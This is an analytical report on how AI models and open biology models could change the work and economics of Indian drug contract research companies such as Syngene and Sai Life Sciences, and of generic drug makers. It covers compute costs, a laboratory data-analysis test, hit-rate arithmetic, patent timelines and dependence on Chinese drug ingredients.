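An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. Once a company has downloaded it, the developer can't switch it off, and confidential data need not go to anyone else. But the company has to provide its own computers and expertise, and it gets no help from the developer if something goes wrong.

General open-weight models such as Kimi can read papers, write code and draft documents, so they are the nearest substitute for Claude. But they need a lot of memory to run. Kimi K2, the first in the series, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes. One of Nvidia's H100 chips holds 80 gigabytes, so a company would need at least seven just to load the model, and in practice it would need a server with eight.

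Anthropic's research costs imply a rent of about $4 an hour for each H100. At that price, running a server with eight of them continuously would cost about $280,000 a year. The same money would buy seven billion tokens of output from Mythos 5.2, far more than most drug companies are likely to need. A company that runs its own model is therefore paying mainly for secrecy and guaranteed access. It could rent the model from a hosting company for much less, but it would then be sending its data to an outsider again.

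Open biology models are smaller and do narrower jobs. Three of the best known have quite different uses:

| Model | What it does | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | Predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together, and how tightly they bind | Choosing which chemical variants to make |
| OpenFold3 | Predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them | Studying a target or an antibody |
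| Evo 2 | Reads and writes DNA sequences, and estimates the effect of mutations | Studying genes and engineering cells |

Boltz-2 is probably the most useful of these to Indian companies, because most of those companies work with small molecules. Its developers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the American drug company Recursion, reported that it predicts binding almost as accurately as physical simulations and runs about a thousand times faster. Each prediction takes seconds on a single chip, so a contract laboratory could rank thousands of possible variants in a day and make only the most promising. The rankings are likely to be least reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data, which are often the ones a client wants to patent.

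OpenFold3, developed by academic and industrial groups, matters partly because its licence allows commercial use and lets companies retrain it on their own data. A drug maker with years of unpublished protein structures could gain an advantage by retraining the model on them, without showing them to anyone. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 does a similar job, but companies may not use the downloadable version commercially. Evo 2 has less to offer a maker of chemical generics. It is also a poor tool for a vaccine company, because its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, for the same reason that Anthropic filters virology.

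None of the three needs a large data centre. Anthropic ran the 7-billion- and 40-billion-parameter versions of Evo 2 on H100 chips with stretches of DNA 8,000 letters long, and Mythos 5.1 made them 1.6 and 1.4 times faster, respectively. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), a later internal model took under four weeks to make more than 30 open biology models about four times faster on average. It also reduced the memory they need, so a single server can predict the structure of very large groups of molecules.

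Anthropic released the improved code for anyone to use, including companies that can't get Mythos. The August protein-design experiment cost up to $10,000 of computing per target, which Anthropic acknowledged was more than most protein designers could afford. If the open models accounted for that whole cost and all ran four times faster, the same work would now cost up to about $2,500. Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio also announced a design competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 entries.

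The biology models can't replace Claude on their own, because someone has to run them and choose between their designs. Without Claude, an Indian company would need a skilled computational biologist to do this, or a general open-weight model that could do it well enough. The company could give an open-weight model such as Kimi the prompt that Anthropic published in August, though the prompt might work less well with a model other than Claude.

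Indian companies that use open models still depend partly on the United States, because the best chips for running them are American. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced AI chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. A similar rule would make it harder for Indian companies to expand, but they would keep the chips and models they already had.

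## Contract research companies: which work AI replaces and which it adds

AI can take over much of the reading, design and data analysis in a drug discovery contract, but it cannot make a compound or test it in animals. Contract research companies such as Syngene, in Bengaluru, and Sai Life Sciences, in Hyderabad, sell both kinds of work, usually together. They could therefore lose some orders because of AI and gain others, but their results so far don't clearly show either effect.

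### The tasks in a discovery contract

Syngene's *Notice of 33rd Annual General Meeting and Annual Report for FY 2025-26* (2026) lists the company's services by stage. Every stage from choosing a target to the first human trial includes both computational and laboratory work. To find a first hit, for example, Syngene can screen a library of molecules on a computer, but its chemists then have to make the promising ones again and confirm that they work. The table divides a typical contract for a small-molecule drug in the same way.

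| Task | What a model can do | What needs a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Literature and target review | Nearly all the searching, reading and summarising | Switching genes off in cells to confirm a target |
| Molecule design | Propose variants, predict binding and side effects, rank the results | Nothing, until someone makes the molecules |
| Synthesis | Suggest a route and write the instructions | Making and purifying each compound |
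| Chemical analysis | Interpret the instruments' files and draft the report | Preparing samples and running the instruments |
| Biological tests | Help choose tests and analyse the readings | Growing cells and exposing them to the compound |
| Animal studies | Estimate a dose and help with data and reports | Dosing, observing and examining the animals |
| Scale-up | Choose experiments and simulate the process | Making larger batches safely and checking their purity |

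Literature and target review is the task most exposed to replacement by AI. A client with Claude Science can search the same databases and may stop paying a contractor to do it. Molecule design is also exposed, but many clients already do it themselves and send the contractor a list of compounds to make. The other five tasks still require an experiment, and AI mostly saves time on the work around it.

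Animal studies are probably the safest from AI, because regulators want measurements from animals before a drug reaches people. They could still decline for another reason, which is that the FDA is encouraging alternatives to animal tests. In Sai Life Sciences' *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), managing director Krishna Kanumuri said he expects this to increase demand for tests on human cells and organoids (small clumps of tissue that imitate an organ), which also need a laboratory.

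Indian contractors also compete on wages. A chemist in Hyderabad costs a client less than one in Boston, but a Claude subscription is no cheaper there, so India loses most of its cost advantage in any task Claude takes over. The advantage in synthesis and biology should last longer, at least until robots can do the work cheaply.

Syngene had 5,778 scientists in March 2026. It doesn't report how they divide their hours between computer and bench work, so outsiders can't calculate what percentage of its business is exposed to AI.

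### Anthropic's test on a contract laboratory's files

There is a direct comparison between Claude and a contract laboratory for chemical analysis. Whenever chemists make a compound, they have to confirm that it is the right one and measure its purity.

Chemists usually check a compound's structure with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The instrument holds a sample in a strong magnetic field and records a radio signal from the sample's hydrogen atoms. Software converts the signal into peaks. The position of a peak shows what a hydrogen atom is bonded to, and its size shows how many hydrogens it represents. The chemist then matches each peak to atoms in the expected structure.

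Chemists mainly measure purity with liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS). The sample flows through a column that separates its components. A detector measures how much ultraviolet light each component absorbs, and a mass spectrometer measures the mass of its molecules. If one component accounts for 96% of the absorption, the chemist reports a purity of about 96%.

In August, Anthropic gave the commercially available model Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence prompt and a contract laboratory's raw files for one sample. Claude worked without an operator or the instrument makers' software. It processed the NMR and LC-MS data at the same time, returning the NMR results in 23 minutes and the LC-MS results in 19. For each NMR peak, its hydrogen count was within 0.08 of the laboratory's. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

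The LC-MS file was in an undocumented format, so Claude worked out how the instrument had encoded the data. Before analysing anything, it confirmed the decoding by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. It also listed the limits of its results, including that this type of instrument gives mass only to the nearest whole unit.

In the NMR data, Claude found 18 peaks and flagged four as probably coming from hydrogens bonded to nitrogen or oxygen. It proposed the standard check, which is to add heavy water and see whether those peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this, and when Claude received the data, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, when only two had. Claude caught the error while checking its work and reached the same conclusion as the laboratory's operator. A contractor would want to know how often Claude misses such errors, which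 one sample can't show.

The test also used a routine quality-control sample with a single main component. Chemists spend more effort on mixtures, unexpected by-products and spectra that don't fit the molecule they meant to make. Anthropic's test included none of these.

It is hard to tell from the 23 and 19 minutes how much time was saved. Anthropic estimates that a chemist usually needs half an hour to an hour to analyse a sample, but the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each NMR spectrum. Claude took more than ten times as long as that, but it also wrote a report, and no chemist had to sit with it.

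The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first NMR measurement. Comparing Claude's time with those four days exaggerates its speed advantage, because Claude later received data from a heavy-water check that the laboratory did not run until the third day. Anthropic attributes such delays to chemists analysing molecules one at a time and having other work to do. Claude asked for the heavy-water check after reading the first spectrum, so with Claude's help the laboratory might have run the check that day and finished several days sooner.

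Automating the analysis would save the contractor a modest amount of staff time. At half an hour to an hour each, 1,000 compounds take 500 to 1,000 hours to analyse, or a quarter to a half of one person's 2,000-hour working year. Assuming a chemist makes two new compounds a week, though difficult ones take longer, making 1,000 compounds keeps ten chemists busy for a year. The analysis is equivalent to 2.5–5% of their time, or more if they also analyse the intermediate products. If Claude replaced only the two minutes of NMR processing per compound, it would save 33 hours.

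Faster analysis is therefore more useful for shortening each round of design than for cutting staff. A chemist who knows the same afternoon that a compound is pure can send it for biological testing the next morning. The contractor would still have to check Claude's work and, in most cases, get the client's consent to use Claude.

### How many tests a binder needs

Better design could reduce laboratories' work more than faster analysis would, because clients would make and test fewer designs that fail. In the August protein-design experiment, 26.8% of Claude's designs bound their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. At 12.5%, the midpoint of the typical range, a client has to test an average of eight designs to find one that binds, compared with about 3.7 at 26.8%.

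A client that wants 100 binders would therefore order about 373 tests instead of 800. The laboratory would get more work than before only if the client sought more than about 214 binders, over twice as many.

This threshold depends heavily on the target. On the twelve harder targets, Claude's hit rate was 17%, or about 5.9 tests per binder, so a client would have to seek only 36% more binders to keep the laboratory equally busy. At the hit rate of nearly 50% that Anthropic later reported for Mythos 5.1, each binder would take about two tests, and the client would have to seek four times as many binders.

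The calculation also leaves out the later tests that each binder needs. If each binder needs five, the total falls from 13 tests per binder to 8.7, and about 50% more binders would bring the total number of tests back to where it was.

Some clients will instead order a fixed number of designs and accept however many binders result, as Anthropic did when it asked for 30 designs per target in each session. For a client that always orders 100 designs, a higher hit rate doesn't reduce the first round of testing, but it produces about 27 binders instead of 12 or 13. With five further tests for each binder, the total rises from about 163 tests to 234. The effect on laboratories depends on whether clients stop when they have enough binders or keep spending a fixed budget.

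All these figures are for small proteins, but Indian contractors do much of their work on small chemical molecules. A similar improvement in that work could affect contractors more, because making a chemical compound takes so much labour. Under the earlier assumption of two compounds a week, a client that reached its candidate after 500 compounds instead of 1,000 would save 10,000 hours of chemists' time, ten to twenty times as much as automating the analysis of all 1,000 would save. Contractors could therefore lose more work to models that help clients order fewer compounds than to models that analyse NMR data.

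### Who keeps the saving

Under many research contracts, the client pays by the full-time equivalent (FTE), one scientist's work for a year, however much gets done. If AI saves a ten-person team a tenth of its time, the client either gets about a tenth more work for the same fee or renews the contract for nine people. The contractor keeps none of the saving unless it can charge more for each scientist.

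This way of charging is spreading into later work. Sai Life Sciences told investors that large drug companies used to develop a production process themselves and then hand it over. Over the past couple of years, several have begun paying for dedicated Sai teams in India and Manchester, England, to help develop processes for mid- and late-stage drugs.

Under a pay-per-task contract, the client pays a set price for each compound, test or study, so the contractor at first keeps any saving from AI. Suppose a contractor charges $100 for a test that costs $80 to run. If AI cuts the cost by 5%, to $76, the contractor's profit rises by a fifth, from $20 to $24. But a rival can buy the same AI model and offer to do the work for $96. The contractor keeps its gain only as long as it has a better tool than its competitors, or better scientists using it.

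With milestone payments, the client pays when the project reaches an agreed result, such as a candidate ready for safety studies. The contractor keeps any savings it makes and also benefits if AI makes success more likely. According to Retchin and colleagues, half of discovery programmes never produce a candidate. If a programme costs the contractor $50 and pays $110 on success, a 50% chance of success gives an average profit of $5. If AI raised that chance to 60%, the average profit would rise to $16. The contractor would also have to absorb the losses from failed programmes, which a small company may not be able to afford.

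Large clients can also claim the savings through open-book pricing, which lets them see the contractor's costs. Sai's finance chief, Siva Chittor, said big drug companies generally use it. Sai aims for an operating margin of 28–30% before depreciation, partly because its large clients seem comfortable with that level. If AI pushed the margin well above that, those clients would probably ask for lower prices. Open-book pricing can also help Sai when costs rise. Sai has asked customers to pay more to cover higher input costs, though Chittor warned that the extra money may arrive after the bills do.

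Contractors on FTE terms therefore have little direct reason to use AI to save labour. Competition gives them a stronger reason, because a client comparing two teams at the same price will prefer the one that gets more done.

### Syngene and Sai in 2026

Of the two companies, only Syngene lost discovery work. If AI were already replacing contract research on a large scale, the other should have lost some too. The table gives revenue in crores of rupees (a crore is ten million) and the change from a year earlier.

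| Period | Syngene | Sai Life Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 3,739 (+3%) | 2,192 (+29%) |
| April–June 2026 | 736 (−16%) | 554 (+12%) |
| July–September 2026 | 833 (−9%) | 659 (+23%) |

Syngene's largest problem was a pause in orders for Librela, an animal medicine it manufactures for the American company Zoetis, which had too much stock. In Syngene's *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), executive chairperson Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw put the effect of losing these orders at nearly $50 million. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about ₹115 crore a quarter at 92 rupees to the dollar, or roughly four-fifths of the fall in April–June. Librela is a finished product, so AI in drug discovery did not cause this loss.

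Syngene also lost research clients, and by the next quarter those losses may have mattered more than Librela. Business Standard's *Syngene expects stronger H2 on order book, Zoetis supplies; retains outlook* (2026) attributes the ₹78 crore fall in July–September revenue to Librela. But it also reports Siddharth Mittal, the chief executive, saying that the manufacturing business was more or less flat even including the loss of Librela. If he was comparing it with the same quarter a year earlier, most of the fall must have come from research.

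Mazumdar-Shaw said Syngene lost the clients because it had drifted into "commoditized" research services, which competitors offered for much less, and chose not to match their prices. She also said the company's revenue had begun to slip the previous year, which was before Anthropic released Claude Science or published its protein designs. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked which services had become commodities, Mazumdar-Shaw suggested that Mittal discuss it with him after the call.

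If those services were mainly data analysis, AI may have helped push prices down. If they were routine synthesis, cheaper laboratories in India or China are a more likely cause. Syngene has not blamed AI, but a client that replaces a contractor with AI does not have to say that is why it left.

Syngene then cut jobs. Mittal said in November that the cuts were almost complete and had fallen particularly on discovery teams after the loss of clients. Syngene had a reason to cut staff even without AI, because its employee costs had risen by about 14% in the year to March while revenue rose by 3%. But the cuts are also what one would expect if AI were replacing scientists. Mittal had told investors in July that technology would play a very important part in lowering costs, so some of the jobs may not come back.

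Sai faced the same AI models and grew. Its discovery research revenue rose by 24% in the year to March. Research and manufacturing both contributed to growth in April–June, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Sai Life Sciences kicks off FY27 on strong note* (2026). Business Standard's *Sai Life soars 10%, hits record high on strong Q2 earnings* (2026) reports healthy growth in both businesses in July–September.

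Much of the growth came from the largest drug companies, which can most easily afford their own AI tools. Sai works with 19 of the world's top 25, and they provided 49% of its revenue in the year to March, up from 28% four years earlier. Kanumuri said that only two or three large companies were actively doing medicinal chemistry in India three years ago, and that every large company was now considering it.

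Sai is also spending heavily on the assumption that this will continue. In May it planned to invest ₹1,100–1,300 crore during the year, more than half of its previous year's revenue. About 35% was for research, including more fume cupboards, the ventilated benches where chemists handle hazardous substances. By the end of September it had invested ₹621 crore. Kanumuri expects new capacity to take two or three years to reach full use, so if Sai has misjudged the effect of AI, the mistake may not appear in its results before 2028.

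In January 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb, an American drug company that uses Claude, agreed to keep its dedicated research centre at Syngene until 2035 and widen the centre's work, which includes discovery chemistry and biology. The company evidently didn't expect AI to make the Indian laboratory unnecessary within nine years. But it signed before the Coefficient deal, and it could keep the centre open with fewer scientists.

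Neither company's revenue figures separate work on AI-designed molecules from other projects, so they can't show how much work AI has brought in. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in demand for contract research, but much weaker evidence about a gradual change. Claude Science came out on 30 June, and a client that wanted a smaller team because of it might have had to wait for its contract to end.

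### Orders leaving China and the BIOSECURE Act

Sai's growth may be due more to geography than to AI. Many drug companies want to depend less on Chinese suppliers, a policy the industry calls "China+1". The US BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts the American government's dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies, mainly Chinese ones, and with contractors that use those companies for government work. This gives drug companies that sell to the government another reason to move their research or manufacturing away from those companies.

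Syngene has described the law's effect in different ways. In the annual report published in July, the outgoing chief executive, Peter Bains, wrote that the modified version that passed had "eliminated any short-term China +1 tailwinds". Elsewhere in the report, the company lists the law among the reasons customers are diversifying faster. Later that month, Mittal, who had just succeeded Bains, told investors that Syngene had a great advantage because some Chinese companies were on the law's list.

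These statements are consistent if the benefit comes slowly. In November, Mittal was talking about growth over the next couple of years, mainly in making biological medicines. Moving production to another country takes a long time, since staff at the new plant have to learn the process and the plant often needs a regulator's approval. The law doesn't seem to have brought Syngene much research work in 2026, and Bains reported that competition from China was still increasing.

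Orders moving to India could also hide a loss caused by AI. Suppose clients spend $100 on outsourced chemistry and India receives $10 of it. If AI reduces the total to $90 while India's share rises from 10% to 12%, Indian companies receive $10.80, which is 8% more than before even though the whole market has shrunk by a tenth. Detecting this would require figures for Chinese and Western contractors as well.

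Demand for discovery work also depends on factors unrelated to China or AI. Syngene reports that expiring patents and pressure on American drug prices have made large companies more selective about early research, and that they prefer to buy drugs already in later stages. That would reduce discovery work. Small biotechnology companies order more when they raise money, and Kanumuri said in May that their funding was up 52% so far in 2026. But he described the formation of new companies as slow and expected a recovery within two years.

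The industry's growth forecasts depend on clients outsourcing a larger share of their research. A forecast in Syngene's annual report shows the world contract research market growing from $84.3 billion in 2024 to $139.8 billion in 2029, as its share of drug companies' research spending rises from 29% to 42%. If the share stayed at 29%, the market would reach only about $97 billion, so nearly four-fifths of the expected growth comes from clients handing over work they now do themselves. AI could slow that shift by making it easier for clients to keep design and planning in-house, even if it replaced no laboratory tests.

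### What the contractors plan to do with AI

The contractors were discussing AI before the Coefficient deal. Kanumuri and Manni Kantipudi of Aragen, another Indian contractor, joined a panel at the BioAsia conference in Hyderabad. *What Does Big Pharma Want From CRDMOs As AI Changes Rules?* (Ravi, 2026) covered the panel for the trade publication Scrip.

Syngene has gone furthest in marketing AI as a service. Its platform, Syn.AI, supports work from choosing targets to designing molecules. In July, Syngene (2026) announced improvements in its design of entirely new molecules and "gigascale" virtual screening, which lets it search much larger libraries of molecules by computer before making any. Another program, SARchitect, shows chemists how changes to a molecule's structure affect its behaviour, and Syngene credits it with reducing duplicated work. The company gives no figures for time saved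 or for how many molecules succeeded.

Mazumdar-Shaw wants AI to help Syngene move beyond low-priced services. This could work if Syngene combines the software with experiments better than its clients can. A client that only wants a virtual screen can get one in many other ways, including by running free models itself. Virtual screening could also reduce Syngene's own laboratory work, because a good screen is meant to keep chemists from making molecules that will fail. A client paying for scientists by the year might then need fewer of them.

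Sai has been more cautious about claiming an advantage. An investor asked Kanumuri whether Sai had built its own AI or used tools that any competitor could buy. He answered that Sai had to depend on external sources for now, and that no single tool would make the difference. Chittor said later in the call that Sai was also building some tools itself. Kanumuri also said that Sai was limited in how far it could use its customers' data. A contractor may have records of thousands of past experiments and still be unable to train a model on them, because the results belong to its clients.

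Kanumuri called AI a "great equalizer" that could help Indian scientists close a productivity gap with those in other countries. If AI makes a team in Hyderabad as productive as one in Boston, Hyderabad's lower wages become more attractive. But AI also makes the Boston team more productive, and it could let a small American company hire fewer people in India. Sai expects AI to become part of its core scientific work over the 18 to 24 months from May 2026, so it doesn't expect to know soon which effect is larger.

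Both companies are putting more emphasis on development and manufacturing, where AI can replace less of the work. About 65% of Sai's planned investment is for that side of the business, and Mazumdar-Shaw has called it Syngene's main source of long-term growth. If AI gives clients more good drug candidates, contractors will have more substances to produce for safety studies and trials. Sai already has 34 molecules on the market, 11 in or just past Phase 3 and about 155 at earlier stages of development.

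Discovery work still matters to this plan because it lets a contractor work on a molecule early and compete to manufacture it later. Sai's managers believe they keep more molecules through to manufacturing than their rivals do, though some clients move theirs to other manufacturers. Syngene admits that it is less successful at this. Most of the new projects at its Mangaluru plant came directly from manufacturing customers, not from its own discovery laboratories.

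Mazumdar-Shaw expects the AI-led change in Syngene's discovery business to show by the end of the financial year, in March 2027. Research revenue will be a better test of this than total revenue, which will rise whether or not the AI plan works because Syngene is due to resume supplying Zoetis in the last quarter of that year.

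## Generic makers: how and when cheaper drug discovery would reach them

Generic makers do not pay for drug discovery, so cheaper discovery would not lower their costs. Some coverage of the Coefficient deal warned that drug companies everywhere must invest in AI. For generic makers, that warning is plausible for factories and paperwork, where a rival with lower costs can quickly take their sales. They would not have many AI-discovered drugs to copy until the late 2040s, though those drugs could reduce demand for older medicines well before then.

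### What a generic costs

A generic maker's largest running cost for an ordinary tablet is often the active ingredient, which it makes itself or buys by weight. It also pays to develop a recipe and press the tablets.

Next, the company compares its copy with the original, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers who take both versions at different times. The study measures the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak level. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's result to the original's has to fall between 80% and 125%. The company then files an application, for which the FDA charged about $322,000 in its 2025 financial year.

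The plant also has to pass inspections, and a bad one can delay every new product the company planned to make there. Bain & Company reports that the share of FDA inspections in India with the worst outcome fell from 19% in 2013 to 9% in 2023, still more than twice the world average of 4%.

Patent litigation can cost a generic maker as much as the scientific work. A drug's owner often adds later patents on its crystal form, formulation or manufacturing process. To launch before these expire, a generic maker has to argue in court that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. In the United States, the first company to challenge them can win 180 days in which the FDA does not approve later challengers' copies, and much of a generic's profit may come from that period.

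None of this money goes toward finding a target or a molecule. Copies of the same drug then compete fiercely on price. *The Pharma Choke Point* (Bollyky, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how American wholesalers ask for bids every day and take the lowest.

Under those conditions a small saving matters. Suppose two companies each make a bottle of pills for $1.00 and sell it for $1.10. If AI helps one of them make it for $0.95, that company can cut its price to $1.04 and still earn nine cents a bottle. The other has to match the price and earns only four cents, but its profit would fall just as much if a rival saved the same five cents through a bigger plant or a cheaper supplier.

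So far, other factors have affected costs more than AI has. Conflict in West Asia pushed up the price of solvents and other petrochemicals in 2026, and raw materials for some medicines became 20–30% more expensive, according to Policy Circle's *Bulk drugs push must fix India's API dependence*. Companies absorbed much of the increase. If raw materials make up half the cost of a medicine, an increase of that size adds 10–15% to the total, compared with the 3–5% improvement that Biocon expects from its whole AI programme.

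### How new drugs affect the makers of old ones

If AI leads to more approved drugs, generic makers will eventually have more to copy. But they already have plenty to choose from. Bain expects more than 1,000 patents on chemical medicines to expire within seven or eight years. Every twenty-year patent that expires before December 2046 has already been filed, so better discovery tools can't add to the supply before then, and AI could help only by getting more of the already patented molecules through trials.

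New drugs can hurt generic makers much sooner, because they compete with older medicines as soon as a regulator approves them. A drug approved in 2035 might take patients from an old generic for more than a decade before anyone could copy it. The low price of generics limits the damage, because insurers and governments are reluctant to replace a pill that costs a few cents. By Bain's figures, generics have 90% of the American market and 70% of the European one, presumably by volume. The losses would be worst where a new drug cures a disease that patients now treat every day, or where a company has spent years developing a copy of a drug that doctors have stopped prescribing.

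AI could also change what companies can patent. A model can generate thousands of variants of a molecule, and a company might try to claim them all. American courts have restricted such claims. In 2023 the Supreme Court threw out two Amgen patents that covered every antibody with a certain effect, because Amgen had not shown how to make the full range. Cheap AI designs might help a company supply more examples and defend a wider claim.

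A broad patent claim on the molecule matters less to a generic maker than to a company designing a rival drug, because the generic maker usually waits for that patent to expire and then copies the molecule exactly. Later patents on crystal forms and manufacturing processes are a bigger obstacle for the generic maker, and AI could help the patent owner find more forms and processes to patent. AI could equally help the generic maker find ones the owner has not patented. The owner has less room to patent new forms in India, where the law refuses patents on new forms of a known substance unless they work better.

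The nearest threat is rivals who develop copies faster, though finishing early doesn't move the patent date. If ten companies are ready to launch an ordinary tablet on the day the patent expires, the one that finished two years early has saved some money but gained little else. Speed is worth more when only one or two companies are ready, which is more common with injections and inhalers, whose copies often need their own clinical trials. Bain expects injections and inhalers to be the largest groups of expiring drugs after pills.

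### A patent filed in 2027

Suppose a company uses today's AI to find a molecule and files a patent on it in January 2027. The patent runs until January 2047. In the United States, the company can ask to extend one patent per drug to make up for time lost to testing. The extension equals half the time spent in human trials plus all the time the FDA spent on its review, counting only time after the patent was granted. It can't exceed five years or leave the patent with more than 14 years to run after approval.

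The table assumes that the patent office grants the patent by January 2029, that human trials begin then, and that the review takes a year.

| Approved in January | Years of trials | Patent years left at approval | Extension (years) | Copies allowed from | Years of protected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2052 | 13 |
| 2037 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 2051 | 14 |
| 2035 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2049 | 14 |
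| 2033 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 2047 | 14 |

The first row is closest to current practice because its ten years from first human trial to approval match IQVIA's 2025 median for clinical development. If AI cut four years from that, approval would come in 2035 and copies in 2049. Generic makers could sell the drug three years sooner, while its owner would gain only one year of protected sales, because the 14-year limit takes a year off the extension for each year of faster approval.

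The effect stops if the drug is approved in 2033 or earlier. The patent then needs no extension, and because copies still can't arrive before 2047, any further time saved benefits only the patent's owner.

Later patents could delay a copy beyond these dates, a successful court challenge could bring it forward, and the owner can gain another six months by testing the drug in children. India does not extend patents, so an Indian company could sell its copy at home from 2047 in every case. It would begin work several years before launch, because both countries let companies make and test a copy for regulators while the patent is in force. Even so, an Indian generic maker would have little reason to spend money on this molecule before the early 2040s.

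### Biosimilars

A biosimilar maker has more to gain from AI than an ordinary generic maker, because it spends far more before launch. Developing a simple generic typically costs a few million dollars, while estimates for a biosimilar usually run from $100 million to $300 million over six to nine years.

Most of the difference comes from the living cells. The company has to create its own cell line, then adjust how the cells grow until their protein closely resembles the original. It compares the two proteins in dozens of laboratory tests and checks in people that the body handles them alike. AI models of cell growth could replace some of the experiments needed to adjust how the cells grow.

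Proposed changes in regulation may save more. Regulators have generally also required a trial in patients to confirm that the biosimilar works as well as the original. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping this requirement for many products because, it said, modern laboratory tests detect differences better than the trials do. It estimated that such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average. That cost is 8–24% of the usual development budget. The European Medicines Agency proposed a similar change the same year.

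Cheaper development would benefit companies everywhere, not just in India. It will probably attract more competitors for each product and bring prices down, as happened with chemical generics. Bain estimates that India's biosimilars have only 1.5–2% of the North American market by value and 1–1.5% of the European one. It expects these exports to follow the path of chemical generics about a decade later.

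The proteins Claude designed in August would fall into this category if they became medicines, because the FDA treats any protein of more than 40 amino acids as a biological drug. American law bars a biosimilar until 12 years after the original's approval, regardless of patents, but this rule would not delay any of the dates in the table.

Patents on biological drugs can hold up copies for longer. The main patent on Humira, AbbVie's arthritis antibody, expired in 2016, but AbbVie had obtained so many others that biosimilars did not reach American patients until 2023. Some future originals will come from China. Bollyky and colleagues count about 32 of the world's 55 late-stage antibody programmes as Chinese, so Indian biosimilar makers may later be copying Chinese drugs and competing with Chinese companies to do it.

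### Dependence on Chinese ingredients

Two weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Science, Latha Jishnu, a columnist for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, asked in *India has a huge drug dependency problem* whether it was the breakthrough that generic makers needed to find new drugs. Jishnu accepts that it could speed up their research if they have scientists skilled enough to direct it and enough money to use it. But Jishnu thinks the industry's more basic problem is that it took comfort in being the "pharmacy of the world" and failed to examine its competitive position, while China overtook it in the materials used to make medicines.

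Trade figures support this. *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India* (Abrol, Rollins and Singh, 2026) compiles official data on India's imports of bulk drugs, which include active ingredients and the intermediate chemicals used to make them.

| Year to March | From China ($ million) | From all countries ($ million) | China's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,849 | 3,141 | 58.9 |
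| 2020 | 2,324 | 3,409 | 68.2 |
| 2022 | 3,126 | 4,718 | 66.3 |
| 2025 | 3,437 | 4,628 | 74.3 |

Between 2020 and 2025, China supplied 91% of the growth in these imports. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, gives a lower figure of 65%, according to The Pioneer's *India's pharma supply chain dependent on Chinese imports, says NITI Aayog* (2026). The institute probably counted a different set of products or years. It found that India depends on China most for products made by fermentation, in which microbes produce them in large tanks.

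These percentages cover only what Indian companies import. India also makes many active ingredients itself. Harjivan (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that India manufactures 47%, by volume, of the active ingredients Americans take for chronic conditions such as heart disease and diabetes.

But Indian active ingredients may still be made from Chinese chemicals. Manufacturers make an active ingredient in steps from simpler compounds called key starting materials. Between 24% and 46.8% of American generic doses made with Indian active ingredients rely on Chinese starting materials, according to Business Today's *Why Washington wants India to break China's hold* (2026). Bollyky and colleagues estimate that China controls the raw or starting materials for 94% of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 70% of paracetamol.

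They also modelled a Chinese ban on exports of both amoxicillin's active ingredient and its main starting material. The world supply of the active ingredient would fall to about 20% of normal. Because companies keep months of stock, the first signs would be higher prices and failed tenders. Shortages would peak 4.5 to 7.5 months after the ban. Drug makers could not simply switch suppliers for the American market, because the FDA has to approve each change.

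Bollyky and colleagues consider it unlikely that China would cut off supplies to a country like India to hurt the United States, since that would affect many countries and medicines at once, and China has usually chosen narrower targets. Still, a cutoff could shut Indian production lines within a year, while a drug designed with today's AI is two decades away from generic competition. Jishnu is therefore right to treat supply as a higher priority than AI drug discovery for a company that depends on generics.

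### What the government's incentives have achieved

The government has tried to reduce the dependence by paying companies to make the materials in India. Under a scheme approved in March 2020, with a budget of ₹6,940 crore, it pays producers a percentage of their sales of 41 listed products. The rate starts at 20% for fermentation products and is 10% for those made by chemical synthesis.

By September 2025, companies had invested ₹4,763 crore, more than the ₹4,330 crore they had promised, according to the Department of Pharmaceuticals' *Annual Report 2025-26*. They had built capacity to make about 55,100 tonnes a year of 26 products. Policy Circle cites later figures of 28 products and 56,800 tonnes. The largest plant whose cost the department gives is Lyfius Pharma's ₹1,910 crore penicillin G factory in Andhra Pradesh. Manufacturers use penicillin G to produce the starting material for amoxicillin.

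Sales have been much less impressive, totalling ₹2,313 crore by September 2025, including ₹508 crore of exports. The remaining ₹1,805 crore, about $210 million at 85 rupees to the dollar, is roughly what India avoided importing over several years. It equals 6% of what India bought from China in the year to March 2025 alone. Much of the capacity is new, and the incentives for fermentation products began only in the year to March 2024, so the import figures may improve.

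A larger scheme for the whole industry, with a budget of ₹15,000 crore, has supported 726 bulk drugs and starting materials, including 191 that the companies had not made before. Their sales came to ₹68,131 crore, but China's share of imports rose as those sales grew.

One reason is that making the active ingredient in India can shift the dependence to its starting materials. The department lists two blood-pressure drugs, telmisartan and olmesartan, among the scheme's successes. Both are angiotensin II receptor blockers. According to *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging* (2026), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, every US-approved active ingredient in that class uses a starting material made only in China.

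Price is another reason. Bollyky and colleagues report that Chinese producers recently sold ingredients and starting materials below cost to cripple the Indian suppliers that the incentives were supporting. Chinese factories also have cheaper power and water, and larger waste-treatment plants. India is building three industrial parks where drug makers will share these services, with a total budget of ₹3,000 crore, but the government has extended the deadline to the year ending March 2027. It is also working on a new scheme that would put more money into research.

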